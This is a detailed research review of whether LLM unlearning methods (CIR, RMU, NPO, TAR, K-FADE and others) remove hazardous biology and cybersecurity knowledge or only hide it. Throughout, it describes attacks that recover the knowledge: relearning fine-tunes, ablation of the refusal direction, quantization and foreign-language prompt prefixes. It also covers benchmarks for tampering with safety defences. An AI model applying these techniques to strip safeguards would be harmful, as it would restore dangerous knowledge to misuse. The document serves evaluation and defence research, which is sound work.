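The exact threshold is hard to trust. Sondej and Yang chose 0.1% by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held in their 50 runs, so a fair test would need new runs. All 50 runs also used variants of CIR on one model and one set of questions. The variants differed in their losses, learning rates and numbers of removed components, but none of them was gradient difference or RMU, the methods Deeb and Roger had used.

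Disruption builds up during a run, so whatever a model forgets before the threshold, it also forgets early. Early forgetting might last longer for a reason unrelated to disruption, such as which facts are forgotten first. Disruption also doesn't always make forgetting reversible. The TAR model in Che and colleagues' tests had lost much of its general ability, yet attacks failed to recover three quarters of its hazardous biology knowledge. TAR may be an exception, because it trains models specifically to resist fine-tuning.

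In explaining Deeb and Roger's study, Sondej and Yang also say incorrectly that it allowed a 5% disruption of the retain loss. The actual limit was a 5% fall in retain accuracy. Loss responds to every small change in the probabilities a model assigns, while accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable, so loss can rise clearly with no fall in accuracy. Deeb and Roger's limit therefore can't be called 50 times as loose as CIR's.

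A 5% limit on MMLU accuracy would still have allowed a much larger drop than Xiao and colleagues later measured in the model that forgot cybersecurity facts with CIR. That model fell from 65.1% to 65.0%, and the limit would have allowed it to fall to 61.8%. The explanation therefore holds despite the error, at least as an account of why so much of the forgetting was fragile.

Deeb and Roger tested stronger unlearning by loosening the limit to 10%, 30% and 100%. If Sondej and Yang are right, this was the wrong direction to search, because allowing more damage only adds forgetting that an attack can undo.

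But a tighter limit wouldn't have made the older methods work either. When Sondej and Yang tuned gradient difference and circuit breakers to stay within 0.1%, neither lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. So with the older methods, a model seems either to forget almost nothing or to forget in a way that an attack can reverse. This supports Deeb and Roger's conclusion about gradient difference, but it weakens the case for extending that conclusion to methods that can make a model forget without the damage.

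### Thresholds and tuning in the CIR paper

The same questions about fairness apply to the papers that report success. In their main comparison, Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let gradient difference and circuit breakers continue until it had risen by 3%. The two older methods had achieved almost nothing at 0.1%, so Sondej and Yang gave them the looser limit and retuned both for it.

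The older methods ended up far less robust than CIR, even though the looser limit gave them a better chance to forget. But according to Sondej and Yang's theory, most of what a model forgets between 0.1% and 3% disruption is reversible, so the looser limit could not have helped much against an attack. The most informative comparison would show every method's accuracy after an attack at several levels of disruption. Sondej and Yang did this only for CIR, which gained little when they raised its limit to 1%.

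The difference in limits also explains one of Sondej and Yang's headline claims, that CIR disrupts general performance 30 times less than the older methods. The 30 is 3% divided by 0.1%. They chose both limits before the comparison, so the ratio reflects their stopping rules more than the methods themselves.

In the final comparison, all three methods got the same amount of tuning. Sondej and Yang set a safe learning rate for the retain data by hand, then tried five unlearning rates for each method. They write that they kept the run with the highest accuracy after the attack, but they presumably meant the lowest, since the highest would be the worst run. When circuit breakers abruptly lost their gains partway through a run, Sondej and Yang also attacked the model from its best point, and it was even less robust.

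CIR had received more attention before that stage, as a new method always does. Its developers had searched for the best number of components to remove, the best loss and the best layers, using a separate fifth of the questions. Their search over layers is useful here because it included circuit breakers. These are the accuracies on cybersecurity questions after an attack, with a limit of 0.5% on disruption and no training on the retain set:

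| Layers changed | Circuit breakers | Circuit breakers with CIR | MLP breaking with CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 47.4% |
| 6–12 | 57.2% | 43.7% | 37.4% |
| 12–18 | 57.3% | 52.3% | 44.5% |
| 18–24 | 56.5% | 52.9% | 48.2% |
| 24–30 | 57.0% | 51.4% | 41.0% |

Circuit breakers did badly whichever layers they changed. The best choice of layers gained only two points over the one that suited CIR, so a poor choice doesn't explain their failure. The choice mattered much more for CIR. With circuit breakers' loss, the CIR filter lowers accuracy by less than four points on layers 18 to 24, but by more than thirteen on layers 6 to 12. An evaluator who had tried only the later layers could reasonably have concluded that CIR fails too.

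The choice of baselines is a weaker part of the paper. Sondej and Yang compared CIR with only two older methods and left out RMU, NPO and TAR. Xiao and colleagues later ran RMU and NPO under the same attack, and CIR kept a large advantage over both.

### TamperBench and equal effort

Researchers who develop a defence have little incentive to attack it as hard as an outsider would. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and others on this point. According to the review, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps in other teams' tests.

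Hossain and colleagues built a common set of attacks and defences to make such results comparable. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, running an automatic search of 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. From each search they took the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack that badly damaged the model could still appear to succeed. One version of Qwen3-8B, for instance, gave answers that looked very harmful after its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

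The harm measure was StrongREJECT, which scores answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 for how far the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B released by the developers of different defences. TAR did best of the five and lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

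Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defences themselves on three models, using the settings from the original papers. Most made little difference. On Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama 3 8B, four of the seven left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. At this stage the comparison was as uneven as Deeb and Roger's, because each attack got 40 trials and the defences were not tuned.

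They went on to tune two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. Because several defences had been designed for weaker attackers, they also prepared a mild attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. The procedure had three steps:

1. They searched for the strongest form of the mild attack on the undefended model.
2. They searched for the defence settings that best resisted that attack.
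3. They searched again for the best mild and full-strength attacks on the tuned model.

Tuning helped against the mild attack. On Qwen3-8B, it cut Booster's score from 0.56 to 0.07, which means that the model hardly complied. An evaluator who had tested only the default Booster on this model would have badly underestimated the defence. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, Booster's score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. On the chat version of Llama, the score for the version of TAR tested fell from 0.39 to 0.22. In five of six cases, the tuned defences also did less damage to general ability than the default ones.

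Tuning the defences made almost no difference against the full-strength attack. Every combination of defence, settings and model scored at least 0.82. This is the best evidence so far that weak defences don't fail merely because their critics didn't tune them.

The effort was still not quite equal. Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences against the mild attack and then tested them on the strong one, so they didn't look for the settings that would best resist the strong attack. They also tuned only two of the seven defences. Tuning against the strong attack might have led to different settings, but Booster and TAR had so little effect on that attack that a large improvement seems unlikely.

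These results apply only indirectly to unlearning. StrongREJECT measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it has recovered lost facts. These defences try to make refusal last, and a model that refuses still has the knowledge. Hossain and colleagues say that their software could also test methods that keep a model ignorant, but they did not study those. The equivalent experiment for knowledge removal would tune CIR, RMU and other methods against full-strength RTT, then search again for the best attack on each tuned model.

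## What an attack's success or failure shows

Even the best attack an evaluator can find doesn't settle whether unlearning removed the knowledge. A successful attack shows that the knowledge was in the weights only if the attack didn't supply it, and when an attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Shankar and colleagues note that existing evaluations rely on indirect measures and don't verify removal. To interpret an attack's result, an evaluator needs to compare it with the results of the same attack on models known to have the knowledge and models known to lack it.

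### Two controls

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. If R is the result of an attack, the odds that the knowledge is present change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{present}\mid R)}{P(\text{absent}\mid R)} = \frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}\times\frac{P(R\mid\text{present})}{P(R\mid\text{absent})}$$

If an attack succeeds on 90% of models that hide the knowledge and on 5% of models that never had it, a success multiplies the odds that a model is hiding the knowledge by 18, and a failure divides them by 9.5. If the attack instead succeeds on only 30% of the models that hide the knowledge, a success still multiplies the odds by six, but a failure lowers them by only about a quarter.

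An evaluator can estimate the 5% by attacking a model that was never trained on the facts, and the 90% by attacking models built to hide them. Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays to run both controls for an attack called retraining on T (RTT).

### Attacks that teach the answers

In the first control, accuracy on V never rose above 31.2%. With 157 test questions, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of many runs could reach 31% without leakage from T to V.

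Small flaws in a dataset can still change whether an attack succeeds. In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the birthdays after unlearning with every method tested. After a reviewer asked about the duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them. RTT then failed to recover most of the information after unlearning with gradient difference or training on false statements. The duplicates didn't simply give away the answers, since the repeated names had different birthdays, and the paper doesn't explain why they mattered so much.

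Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found leakage in TOFU, a more widely used benchmark. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it could not have known anything about these authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge.

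The model may have picked up patterns in how the questions were written, or just learned to answer in the right format. Each author also had ten questions, so training questions could contain hints about test questions unless the split put all of an author's questions in the same set. Hu and colleagues' control on TOFU found no leakage, but they asked for book titles, which are much harder to guess than one of four options.

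Prompts can also raise scores without reversing any unlearning. Łucki and colleagues had found a 100-token prompt that restored an RMU model's accuracy to about 54%. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and that encoding the right answers would take about 1,430. They conclude that the prompt itself might contain the answers.

That calculation shows only that the prompt is long enough. Łucki and colleagues tuned it on six questions, which contain almost no information about the answers to more than a thousand others. The search also used the original model's hidden states, but only to make the unlearned model's states on the tuning data resemble them. It is hard to see how this could put hundreds of unrelated answers into the prompt.

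An experiment by Feng and colleagues is a better reason for caution. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology questions until it had overfitted, then used this copy and seven of the questions to search for a prompt. This prompt raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as the prompt injecting knowledge. The prompt may instead have helped a small model use what it already knew, but either way the gain had nothing to do with unlearning. Evaluators should therefore run the same attack on the original model, as Deeb and Roger do when they calculate the recovery rate.

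The paper recommends that evaluators report an "injection budget", the amount of information an attack may add. But a count of bits is a poor substitute for a control. The answers to the 628 facts in T total 1,256 bits, nearly as many as the prompt could hold, but they do little harm to the test if none of them bears on V.

### Facts hidden one by one

RTT works by reversing a general tendency to hide facts, so it might fail on a model that hides some facts and freely gives others of the same kind. For their second control, Deeb and Roger built such a model:

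1. They fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays until it got 98% of them right, without changing the second half of its layers. Everything it learned about the birthdays was therefore in the first half.
2. They then froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second half. The forget set contained some of the birthdays and the retain set contained others.
3. They ran RTT on the result.

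After the second step, the model got 35% of the forget-set birthdays right and 82% of the retain-set ones. The forget-set birthdays were still in the weights, because the layers that stored them had not changed. RTT quickly raised accuracy on them to 83%, about the same as on the retain-set birthdays.

This is good evidence that RTT can recover selectively hidden facts, but one training run hid all of them in the same half of the model's layers, so training on T could weaken whatever hiding mechanism the facts shared. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that RTT may fail if unlearning hides each fact in a separate part of the model, such as a different layer. They also say it's unclear how well the result carries over to knowledge that was hidden unintentionally.

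### Could CIR and MCU hide facts separately?

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) could plausibly hide knowledge in this way, because it is designed so that unlearning one fact barely affects others. That selectivity would also protect facts that the method had only suppressed.

Suppose that CIR blocked each fact with its own small change to the weights and left a usable trace of the fact elsewhere. Training on T would undo the changes that block the facts in T but have little effect on those that block the facts in V, because the two sets of changes have little in common. Accuracy on V would stay near chance, just as it would if the facts were gone. RTT's failure is therefore weaker evidence of removal for CIR than it would be for a method such as RMU, which distorts all forget-set text in the same way.

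The same applies to Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which confines its loss to directions that texts on a topic don't share. The attack that restored the original model's activations also trained on T and tested on V, so it doesn't rule out separate hiding either.

These methods may do more than block facts, because their loss shrinks the original signal in the output of the modules it acts on, whereas RMU adds a large random signal on top. But the rest of the model could still contain another copy of the fact. Sondej and Yang's own measurements suggest that unlearning an English sentence has a much smaller effect on the same fact in Russian.

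One test that would help decide whether CIR removes knowledge is a harder version of the birthday experiment, in which the evaluator deliberately hides each birthday in a different layer. If RTT recovered the birthdays, its failure against CIR would be much stronger evidence of removal. If it didn't, accuracy near chance after RTT would be weak evidence that knowledge had been removed.

Another test would train the model directly on facts from V, with true answers for half of them and false answers for the rest. A model with no trace of the facts should learn both equally fast. If it learned the true answers faster, some information about them must have survived. This follows from Deeb and Roger's definition, under which the weights should not depend on which answer was true. The false answers would have to be as plausible as the true ones, which could be checked on a model that had never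 learned the facts.

Finally, an evaluator could use attacks that don't use one fact to recover another, such as asking each question in other languages or searching for a separate prompt for each fact. A searched prompt would need the same control as before, because a search aimed at a known answer can produce a prompt that supplies the answer.

### Different mechanisms of hiding

Obfuscation covers several mechanisms, and an attack that works against one may not work against another. A model may detect a hazardous topic and refuse to answer. Its hidden states may be distorted whenever the topic comes up, or it may be so broadly damaged that it can't answer much on any topic. In each case, the model scores poorly before an attack even though the knowledge can still be in its weights.

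A small experiment from 2026, published as a blog post, tried to tell these mechanisms apart in six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. It built on earlier work by Andy Arditi and others, who had found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction r in the hidden states. Anyone with access to the model can delete that direction from each hidden state h, with r scaled to length one:

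$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

If unlearning worked by triggering refusals, deleting the refusal direction should bring the answers back. Only one of the six models had a clean refusal direction. This model, here called invariant RMU, used a version of RMU with an added penalty meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. Deleting the direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not improve its WMDP biology score (the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points), so refusals were not holding the score down.

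The other five models allowed no clear test. In the ordinary RMU model, deleting the direction removed only some of the refusals. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to hazardous questions already complied with most harmful requests, so it had few refusals to remove. The remaining three produced text too broken to interpret.

A second direction had much more effect. It was the average difference between the original and unlearned models' hidden states on forget-set prompts. Deleting it raised the invariant RMU model's score from 34% to 58%, so a distortion specific to the topic was hiding knowledge that had nothing to do with refusal. The experiment also fine-tuned all six models on school mathematics. These are the WMDP biology scores, where the original model gets 73%:

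| Unlearning method | Before | Topic direction deleted | Fine-tuned on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28% | 54% | 70% |
| Invariant RMU | 34% | 58% | 58% |
| NPO | 27% | 56% | 49% |
| Invariant NPO | 27% | No confirmed gain | 44% |
| "I don't know" training | 35% | 42% | 40% |
| Gradient difference | 26% | No confirmed gain | 54% |

Mathematics problems can't teach a model virology, so the gains in the last column are hard to explain unless the models still had some of the knowledge. The gradient difference model had been damaged more generally. Its MMLU score rose from 25% to 55% during the same fine-tuning, which suggests that the training repaired its ability to answer questions of any kind. Someone who had only tried deleting a direction would have found no remaining knowledge in this model.

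### How the verdict depends on the attack

Tests that use only prompts can make a method look far better than it is. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried hand-designed prompts on eight unlearning methods and three model families. They rewrote WMDP biology questions as conversations or poems, translated them, replaced technical terms with variables, and added irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text before them.

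Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) failed when the prompt included Hindi text. The ELM version of Zephyr-7B averaged about 30% across the rewritten prompts but scored 57.3% with the Hindi text, compared with 66.5% for the original model. No prompt had a comparable effect on the other seven methods. Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU and Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) remove knowledge robustly, but say TAR's resistance may come partly from a loss of general ability.

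That conclusion doesn't follow for RMU, because Łucki and colleagues had already recovered most of the lost accuracy in an RMU version of the same model by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated passages. The hand-designed prompts failed because they were weak attacks on this method. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers in the prompt study were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored the rest at 25%, so the overall figure of about 30% largely reflects the score they assigned to incorrectly formatted answers.

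Fine-tuning attacks also differ from one another. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used twelve methods to unlearn WMDP biology from Llama 3 8B Instruct and attacked each resulting model in two ways. In-domain relearning used 100 steps on the forget set, with four examples per step. Out-of-domain fine-tuning used 250 steps, with 32 examples per step, on unrelated tasks: school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

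In-domain relearning restored more of the lost performance than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, although it used only 400 samples compared with 8,000. Some of that difference may be new learning, since the forget set covers the tested subject. Among methods without special protection, those that push the model's predictions away from the original ones, such as NPO and gradient difference, generally resisted relearning better than RMU and circuit breakers. The order could reverse with unrelated fine-tuning, where RMU did better than NPO on multiple-choice questions.

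That reversal is not consistent across experiments. In the blog experiment, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the RMU model's score by 41 points and the NPO model's by only 23. Both experiments used the same original model, but the unlearned versions and training settings differed. The safer conclusion from Fan and colleagues' results is that evaluators need to run both attacks, because resistance to one doesn't imply resistance to the other.

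The format of the attack data also matters. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with full documents, then fine-tuned each on both formats. Relearning tended to take fewer samples when the attack used the same format as the unlearning. An evaluator who doesn't know which format the developer used may therefore underestimate how much knowledge remains in the model. Deeb and Roger's main result is more impressive given this pattern, because they unlearned plain sentences but attacked with multiple-choice questions.

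Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, is a useful attack because it adds no training data and so can't teach the model anything. Fan and colleagues compared the same models at full precision and at four bits per weight. For the Harry Potter books in the MUSE benchmark, the scores measure how well the model answers questions about the text. For WMDP, the forget score is biology accuracy and the retain score is MMLU.

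| Benchmark and method | Forget score, full → 4-bit | Retain score, full → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Books, NPO | 2.1 → 30.3 | 55.3 → 48.8 |
| Books, RMU | 24.4 → 8.2 | 59.6 → 25.8 |
| WMDP, NPO | 28 → 28 | 46 → 46 |
| WMDP, RMU | 27 → 26 | 60 → 56 |

Rounding the weights raised NPO's forget score on the books from almost nothing to 30.3. The knowledge must already have been in the weights, because rounding adds none. RMU's forget score fell, but so did its retain score, so the compressed model had become worse at answering questions in general.

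On WMDP, quantization recovered nothing from either method, but fine-tuning on a few unrelated passages had brought back much of the biology knowledge in Łucki and colleagues' versions of both methods. Quantization gives strong evidence that knowledge remains when it recovers that knowledge, though its failure is very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### How multiple-choice scores mislead

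The scoring method can change the conclusion even when the attack stays the same. With the searched prompt, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy on WMDP biology when they counted the most probable letter as the answer, but 26.3% when they checked the text the model wrote. Similarly, fine-tuning tended to restore the original accuracy when the researchers scored by letter, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly for NPO.

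They conclude that such attacks don't establish whether the information is in the model. That is too cautious when leakage has been ruled out, because a model without the knowledge can't pick the right multiple-choice answer far more often than chance. A model that does so but writes poor answers may be less dangerous, but it still has the knowledge.

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two methods. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that makes a model give the right answer, and counted the attack as a success if that text was short enough. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, unlearning lowered the success rate slightly. When the right letter had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, both RMU and NPO lowered it a lot. For written answers on biology, RMU lowered the success rate, but NPO raised it above that of the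 original model.

Multiple-choice tests also fail to distinguish forgetting from losing the ability to write. Fan and colleagues describe a question about the risks of synthesizing the genomes of RNA viruses. The NPO and RMU models chose the same wrong letter, which counts as successful unlearning. But when asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an irrelevant phrase. A model that had never been trained on virology would still write sentences. The NPO model also gave all four letters scores close to zero, so its choice among them meant very little.

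High scores after an attack need checking for the same reason. In the blog experiment, the two RMU models answered some questions correctly only after the topic direction was removed. In a small sample of these, the written reasoning supported the right answer in 40% to 47% of cases. For questions the models had answered correctly all along, the figure was only 60% to 63%. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearning rather than the attack. Multiple-choice accuracy thus overstates how much usable knowledge an attacker recovers.

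### Who holds the weights

An attack that works on a released model may not matter for one that stays on a company's servers. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed a method called K-FADE that makes this difference especially clear. It raises the loss on the forget set while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible. Each step has the form

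$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, G^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

The gradient points towards weights that do worse on the forget set. The matrix G measures how strongly each change to the weights would alter the model's predictions on the retain set. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of G shrinks the parts of the step that would disturb those predictions and enlarges the parts that wouldn't. G is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so K-FADE approximates it with two much smaller matrices for each layer it changes.

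On Zephyr-7B, K-FADE lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU and ELM did, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. On general instructions, K-FADE changed the model's predictions slightly more than half as much as RMU did.

This precision did not protect K-FADE against fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues trained all the weights for 200 steps, with eight samples per step, on Wikipedia text, ordinary biology papers or a small part of the forget set. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia text better than RMU and ELM, but training on related documents brought back nearly all the lost accuracy. They state that the method is not an effective defence for open-weight models.

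A provider that keeps the weights has a further option. It can save the change that unlearning made and add it again after a customer's fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \left(\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}\right)$$

Adding the change back lowered WMDP biology accuracy again, even in models that had been fine-tuned on forget-set documents. This worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM, although it restored only part of the original effect. It takes a single addition, so a company could apply it with little compute to every model its customers fine-tune.

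The same model can therefore fail as an open release but still be defensible behind a fine-tuning service. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to add the change back. A customer of the service never receives the weights and can reach the knowledge only by prompting the restored model. The provider needs to know how the restored model responds to prompt attacks, including unusual ones such as a passage of Hindi before the question, but it doesn't need to have removed the knowledge.

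## Facts learned in pretraining and facts added by fine-tuning

Most of the evidence that unlearning only hides knowledge comes from facts that models learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger also tested facts that they had taught a model by fine-tuning. For two of their three unlearning methods, retraining on T (RTT) brought back very little. This result is a counterexample to the view that simple methods never remove knowledge, but it may be due more to how the model learned the facts than to the methods.

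### The invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger paired randomly generated names with random years of birth, such as Aidan Li with 1965. They fine-tuned a model on these pairs, unlearned them with gradient difference, RMU or training on false statements, and then ran RTT. As in their main tests, they allowed unlearning to lower retain accuracy by no more than 5%.

For facts added by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on false statements. For pretrained facts, it had exceeded 88% after every method.

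A recovery rate of 35% sounds as if a third of the knowledge came back, but most of that figure is guessing. Let A be accuracy on V after RTT. The result means that

$$A_{\text{unlearned}} < 0.35\,A_{\text{taught}}$$

where the taught model has learned the birthdays and not unlearned them. Its accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the unlearned models scored below 35% on a test where guessing gets 25%. In a related experiment, a model taught the birthdays got 98% of them right. If the taught model did as well here, the unlearned models scored below 34.3%, and RTT restored at most about one in eight of the birthdays that the model had known.

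Even that is probably too high, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after RTT. Deeb and Roger picked the best run in both cases, so 31.2% is a fairer floor than 25%. Measured from that floor, RTT restored less than 5% of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger put the sampling error at up to 5.5 points, which is more than the gap between 31.2% and 34.3%. So on this test, the two unlearned models were hardly distinguishable from a model that had never learned the birthdays.

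RTT can fail to recover knowledge that is still present, but two other results make that less likely here. RTT recovered the same kind of birthdays after RMU, so it works on such facts when a method has only hidden them. It also recovered them when Deeb and Roger kept gradient difference from changing the layers that stored them. When gradient difference could change those layers, RTT recovered almost nothing, most likely because gradient difference had erased the birthdays.

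The case is weaker for training on false statements, because this method uses all four answer options except the right year. An attacker who could tell which three years the model had seen during unlearning could work out the fourth. The weights may therefore still contain some information about the answer, although RTT did not recover it.

### Removal, or shallow learning

One reading is that simple methods can remove knowledge, since gradient difference is about the simplest there is. If so, the general claim that unlearning only hides knowledge is false.

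Deeb and Roger favour another explanation. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse, as Samyak Jain and others had observed in 2024. If so, unlearning the birthdays mostly reversed this recent training, and the result is little evidence about facts that a model learned from trillions of tokens. They therefore recommend testing on pretrained facts. They also point out that they tried only one dataset of fine-tuned facts. The result was sensitive to the details of that dataset, since it appeared only after they had replaced a few duplicate names.

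Both readings can be true. Gradient difference may have removed the birthdays because they were easy to remove. The disagreement is over how far the result extends, which depends on what made them easy to remove.

The fine-tuned facts differ from the pretrained facts in several ways at once. They are invented, the model learned them last, and nothing else it knows depends on them. Their isolation alone doesn't explain the result. The dates in the Years set are nearly as isolated, since knowing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man, yet RTT recovered them. RMU's failure shows that being learned last isn't enough either. A fact may be easy to remove and still survive a method that mainly distorts the model's hidden states.

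### Invented authors and the depth of unlearning

Hu and colleagues found that facts added by fine-tuning can also come back after unlearning. In their TOFU test, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. The attacker knew one book by each author and tried to recover the other titles.

Success depended on how long the unlearning had run. Against lightly unlearned versions of the model, the attack recovered titles more than 70% of the time. The further unlearning had gone, the harder recovery became. For a version with 30 steps of unlearning, Hu and colleagues give these success rates, next to those for a copy of Phi-1.5 that had only ever seen the attack data:

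| Steps of relearning | Unlearned model | Never taught the other titles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 0% |
| 48 | 30% | 0% |
| 60 | 20% | 0% |

The control rules out the attack data as the source of the titles. Some of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights after 30 steps of unlearning, even though the model had learned it by fine-tuning.

Longer relearning made the attack less effective because the model began to copy the attack data. For example, one author's books were "Promise by the Seine", which the attacker knew, and "Le Petit Sultan". The model produced "Le Petit Sultan" after 30 steps of relearning, but after 48 steps it produced "Promise by the River Algiers" instead. An evaluator who had run only the longer attack would have counted "Le Petit Sultan" as forgotten.

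The success rates also don't count partial recovery. For a book called "The Whisper of Hearts", the relearned model gave "The Whispering Heart", which Hu and colleagues scored as a failure. A model with no trace of the title would be unlikely to come that close.

General damage to the model explains the effect of depth as well as the idea that each step of gradient ascent erases a little more knowledge. Gradient ascent does nothing to preserve other abilities, and after 30 steps the model answered a question about an author's books with a made-up title followed by repeated fragments such as "His name. He is yes." A model in that state may be unable to produce a title that is still partly stored in its weights. The birthday result is better evidence of removal because the limit on how much retain accuracy could fall makes general damage an unlikely cause.

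The two experiments also differ in ways that could make TOFU easier to attack. Hu and colleagues unlearned with LoRA, and they report that such unlearning is easier to reverse. Their attack data also covered the same authors as the test questions, whereas the invented birthdays in the other experiment were unrelated to each other. The test had only two questions about each of ten authors, so the percentages are rough.

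### How often the model saw a fact

Another possible reason for the difference is how often a fact appears in training. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested this by training four small GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million weights, on 10,000 biographies of invented people, which were part of the training data from the start. One randomly chosen group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. The training data also included questions and answers for half of the people, from which the models learned to answer questions about the others.

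By the end of training, the models answered around 80% of questions correctly for both the frequent and the rare people. Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer, and checked whether they could still complete that person's biography. With gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups, but accuracy on the biographies stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent people than for the rare ones.

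Two facts that a model answers equally well before unlearning can differ in how hard they are to unlearn. The groups differed only in how often they were repeated, so the stage of training and ties to other knowledge can't explain the gap. Larger models kept more of the biographies while their answers to the questions got worse. Training the model to say "I don't know" left accuracy on the biographies at 98% or more for both groups.

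Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred close together in that text. In each of three datasets, the frequent facts were at least 100 times as common as the rare ones. For the same loss of general ability, unlearning worsened answers about rare facts more than answers about frequent ones. In some cases the model stopped giving the answers to frequent facts but could still tell whether a stated answer was true, never scoring below 99%. Frequent real facts also tend to be connected to many other facts, so this test can't separate the effect of repetition from that of entanglement, which the test with invented biographies could.

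Krishnan and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning the unlearned models would bring the facts back. A high score on biography completion can show that knowledge remains, but a low score doesn't show that it is gone. Their result is therefore evidence that rare facts are easier to suppress in more than one format, but only indirect evidence that they are easier to remove.

Repetition also matters for facts added by fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues taught a model lists of names, they could recover a pair that had occurred seven times in each list but not one that had occurred once. How firmly a model has learned a fact may therefore matter as much as when it learned it. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) argues more broadly that how training data present knowledge may affect how hard that knowledge is to unlearn, and that most research overlooks this by treating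 the trained model as given.

### A direct comparison

In the closest thing to a side-by-side test, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*) paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones. They fine-tuned two models that take images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on the invented halves. They then unlearned each set with NPO at the same settings and tracked performance on the forget set.

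In both models, performance on the fine-tuned facts dropped sharply within the first epoch, while performance on the pretrained facts declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when Chew and colleagues averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods caused almost no forgetting and others severely damaged the model.

This supports the view that the two kinds of knowledge respond differently to unlearning. But Chew and colleagues measured how fast answers disappear and did not try to bring them back. They also used LoRA both to add the invented facts and to unlearn, which may make the additions unusually easy to undo.

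They offer a mathematical argument as well. For fine-tuned facts it is simple: the weights from before fine-tuning, θ₀, don't contain the facts, so going back to them removes the facts at no cost to what the model knew then. For pretrained facts there are no such weights to return to. Suppose unlearning has to lower the model's score on the target facts by γ, and that moving the weights by a distance d changes this score by at most Kd. The weights then have to move by at least γ/K. Suppose also that any move of length d costs the model at least μd²/2 in other knowledge, apart from a possible gain of at most ε₀d. The loss of other knowledge is then at least

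$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive as long as ε₀ is small enough. When ε₀ is zero, doubling the required forgetting quadruples this minimum loss.

The argument for pretrained facts largely assumes its conclusion. Its premise is that every change to the weights damages other knowledge, which rules out directions that affect only the target. Methods such as Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) are designed to find such directions, and CIR lowered accuracy on pretrained facts with very little disruption. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and call the bound conditional. The bound also concerns the model's score on the target facts, so it applies equally to hiding and removing them.

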